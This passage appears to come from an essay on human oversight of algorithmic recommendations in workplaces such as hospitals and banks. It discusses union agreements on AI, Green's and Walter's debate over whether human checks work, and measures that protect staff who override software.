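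Peltz (2026) reported that a union for more than 4,000 nurses reached a tentative deal with the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system in February 2026, after a strike. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which criticised the deal, writes that it allows nurses to use clinical judgement when they disagree with an AI recommendation, but doesn't stop the hospital from replacing them with AI. A nurse who expects to lose their job to AI may care more about the lack of job protection than about the freedom to disagree.

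Other agreements give staff a say before an override is needed. Nurses at the University of California, which runs UC Davis, negotiated a central role in selecting, designing and validating new technology, according to CNA's *Tentative Agreement Reached*. The union's summary lists no right to override. At Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, a 2025 agreement set up a task force of five managers and five union representatives to advise on AI. Kochan, Kelly and Minster, who observed the talks, report in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) that both sides thought human decision-making authority was essential but disagreed about what it meant in practice.

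When workers have a say in choosing a system, they share the risk of objecting to it. A union representative who objects to a faulty tool speaks for thousands of people, whereas a nurse who overrides it at a bedside has to defend that decision alone. But the task force's recommendations can't help a nurse whose supervisor complains about an override.

### Green's critique and a reply

Ben Green thinks human-oversight rules can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect. They accept bad recommendations and override good ones. The promise of a human check also makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm it couldn't otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the person who was supposed to catch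 the error rather than the people who chose the system.

Companies use human review as a defence. UnitedHealth points to its doctors, and RealPage points to the managers who can reject the rents its software recommends. Neither defence proves that the software was flawed, but each shifts attention from the software to people whose freedom to disagree is in dispute.

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then to get public approval before using it.

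Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, agrees that people are unreliable checkers but argues for testing oversight instead of giving up on it. His main example is Allegheny County, where staff overruled many of the mistaken scores. Walter groups Green with researchers who want to abandon human oversight altogether. This overstates the disagreement, because Green would allow oversight where there is evidence that it works.

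Green and Walter differ more on what should happen when the evidence on human oversight is bad. Green argues that an agency that can't show its oversight works has lost an important part of its case for using the algorithm. Walter would limit or prohibit the human check if it made decisions worse, which could leave decisions to the algorithm alone. That might work in the city where most bail judges did worse than the algorithm, but it would have been disastrous in the case of Robodebt.

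Walter also describes an online experiment that he ran with Biermann and Horton. Participants who received a simple explanation of a biased algorithm were more likely to spot the bias, but their decisions were no better on average. Those who received feedback on their past decisions improved at both spotting the bias and making decisions. Walter expects feedback to help most when the task, the algorithm and the person stay the same.

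Tests like this measure whether people can recognise a bad recommendation, but the participants don't answer to a manager. Suppose overseers in a trial reject 80 of 100 wrong recommendations. If fear of their manager at work leads them to keep quiet about half of the errors they notice, they will reject only 40. A regulator that relied on the trial would greatly overestimate the protection overseers provide, so it should also test oversight in the workplace, for example by slipping known errors into the recommendations.

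### Matching the remedy to the pressure

An employer or lawmaker who wants honest disagreement has several options, which work on different pressures:

| Measure | What it can reduce | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Protected overrides | Fear of losing pay, standing or a job | Targets that penalise overrides indirectly |
| Recorded reasons | Blame when an override turns out badly | The time it takes to write them |
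| Independent review | Pressure from superiors and owners | Dependence on what the organisation discloses |
| Judging before seeing the recommendation | Automation bias | Any reason to switch afterwards |

Recorded reasons can protect people or deter them, depending on how the employer uses the record. Suppose the loan officer must write a note about the applicant's new contract, and the effort is equivalent to a €1 cost. If the bank accepts a sensible note as a defence and drops the €100 deduction, approving the loan is worth 0.92 × €5 − 0.08 × €40 − €1 = €0.40 to the officer, who therefore approves it. If the bank keeps the deduction and only counts the notes, approving the loan costs the officer €7.60 on average, compared with €6.60 if no note were required.

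Allegheny's staff described something closer to the second arrangement, and the RealPage settlement doesn't stop landlords from adopting it. An employer could make the records less threatening by also requiring staff to explain why they followed some recommendations, so that disagreeing isn't the only choice that creates paperwork.

By keeping individual records away from managers, the Right to Override Act would also prevent employers from using the records to find out whose overrides tend to be right, or to give staff the kind of feedback that helped in Walter's experiment. A compromise would be to show each person their own results and give managers only the totals for the group.

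Independent review works best if the reviewer doesn't report to whoever wants the recommendation followed, and checks a sample of all decisions. Reviewing only overrides would further discourage managers from disagreeing. A reviewer also needs the full file. The Ombudsman who examined Robodebt was independent of the departments that ran it, but officials misled him about its history.

Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation prevents it from shaping their first opinion. Withholding some recommendations altogether, as McLaughlin and Spiess proposed for bail courts, goes further. But deciding first doesn't remove an evaluator's influence. The Upwork workers in Almog's study always answered before seeing the AI system's advice, and they still took less of its good advice when someone could see them change their answers.

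However, it would leave evidence of what people believed. If a naviHealth coordinator wrote down an estimate of 22 days, then saw a prediction of 17 and supported only 17, the patient's lawyer could ask why. An employer may resist the idea to avoid creating such evidence.

None of these measures removes the pressure of a target that staff can meet only by agreeing with the software. A naviHealth coordinator with full legal protection and a well-documented reason could still have missed the 1% target by supporting a longer stay. To remove that pressure, the company would have had to change the target, perhaps by judging coordinators on how many of their patients went home safely and stayed out of hospital.
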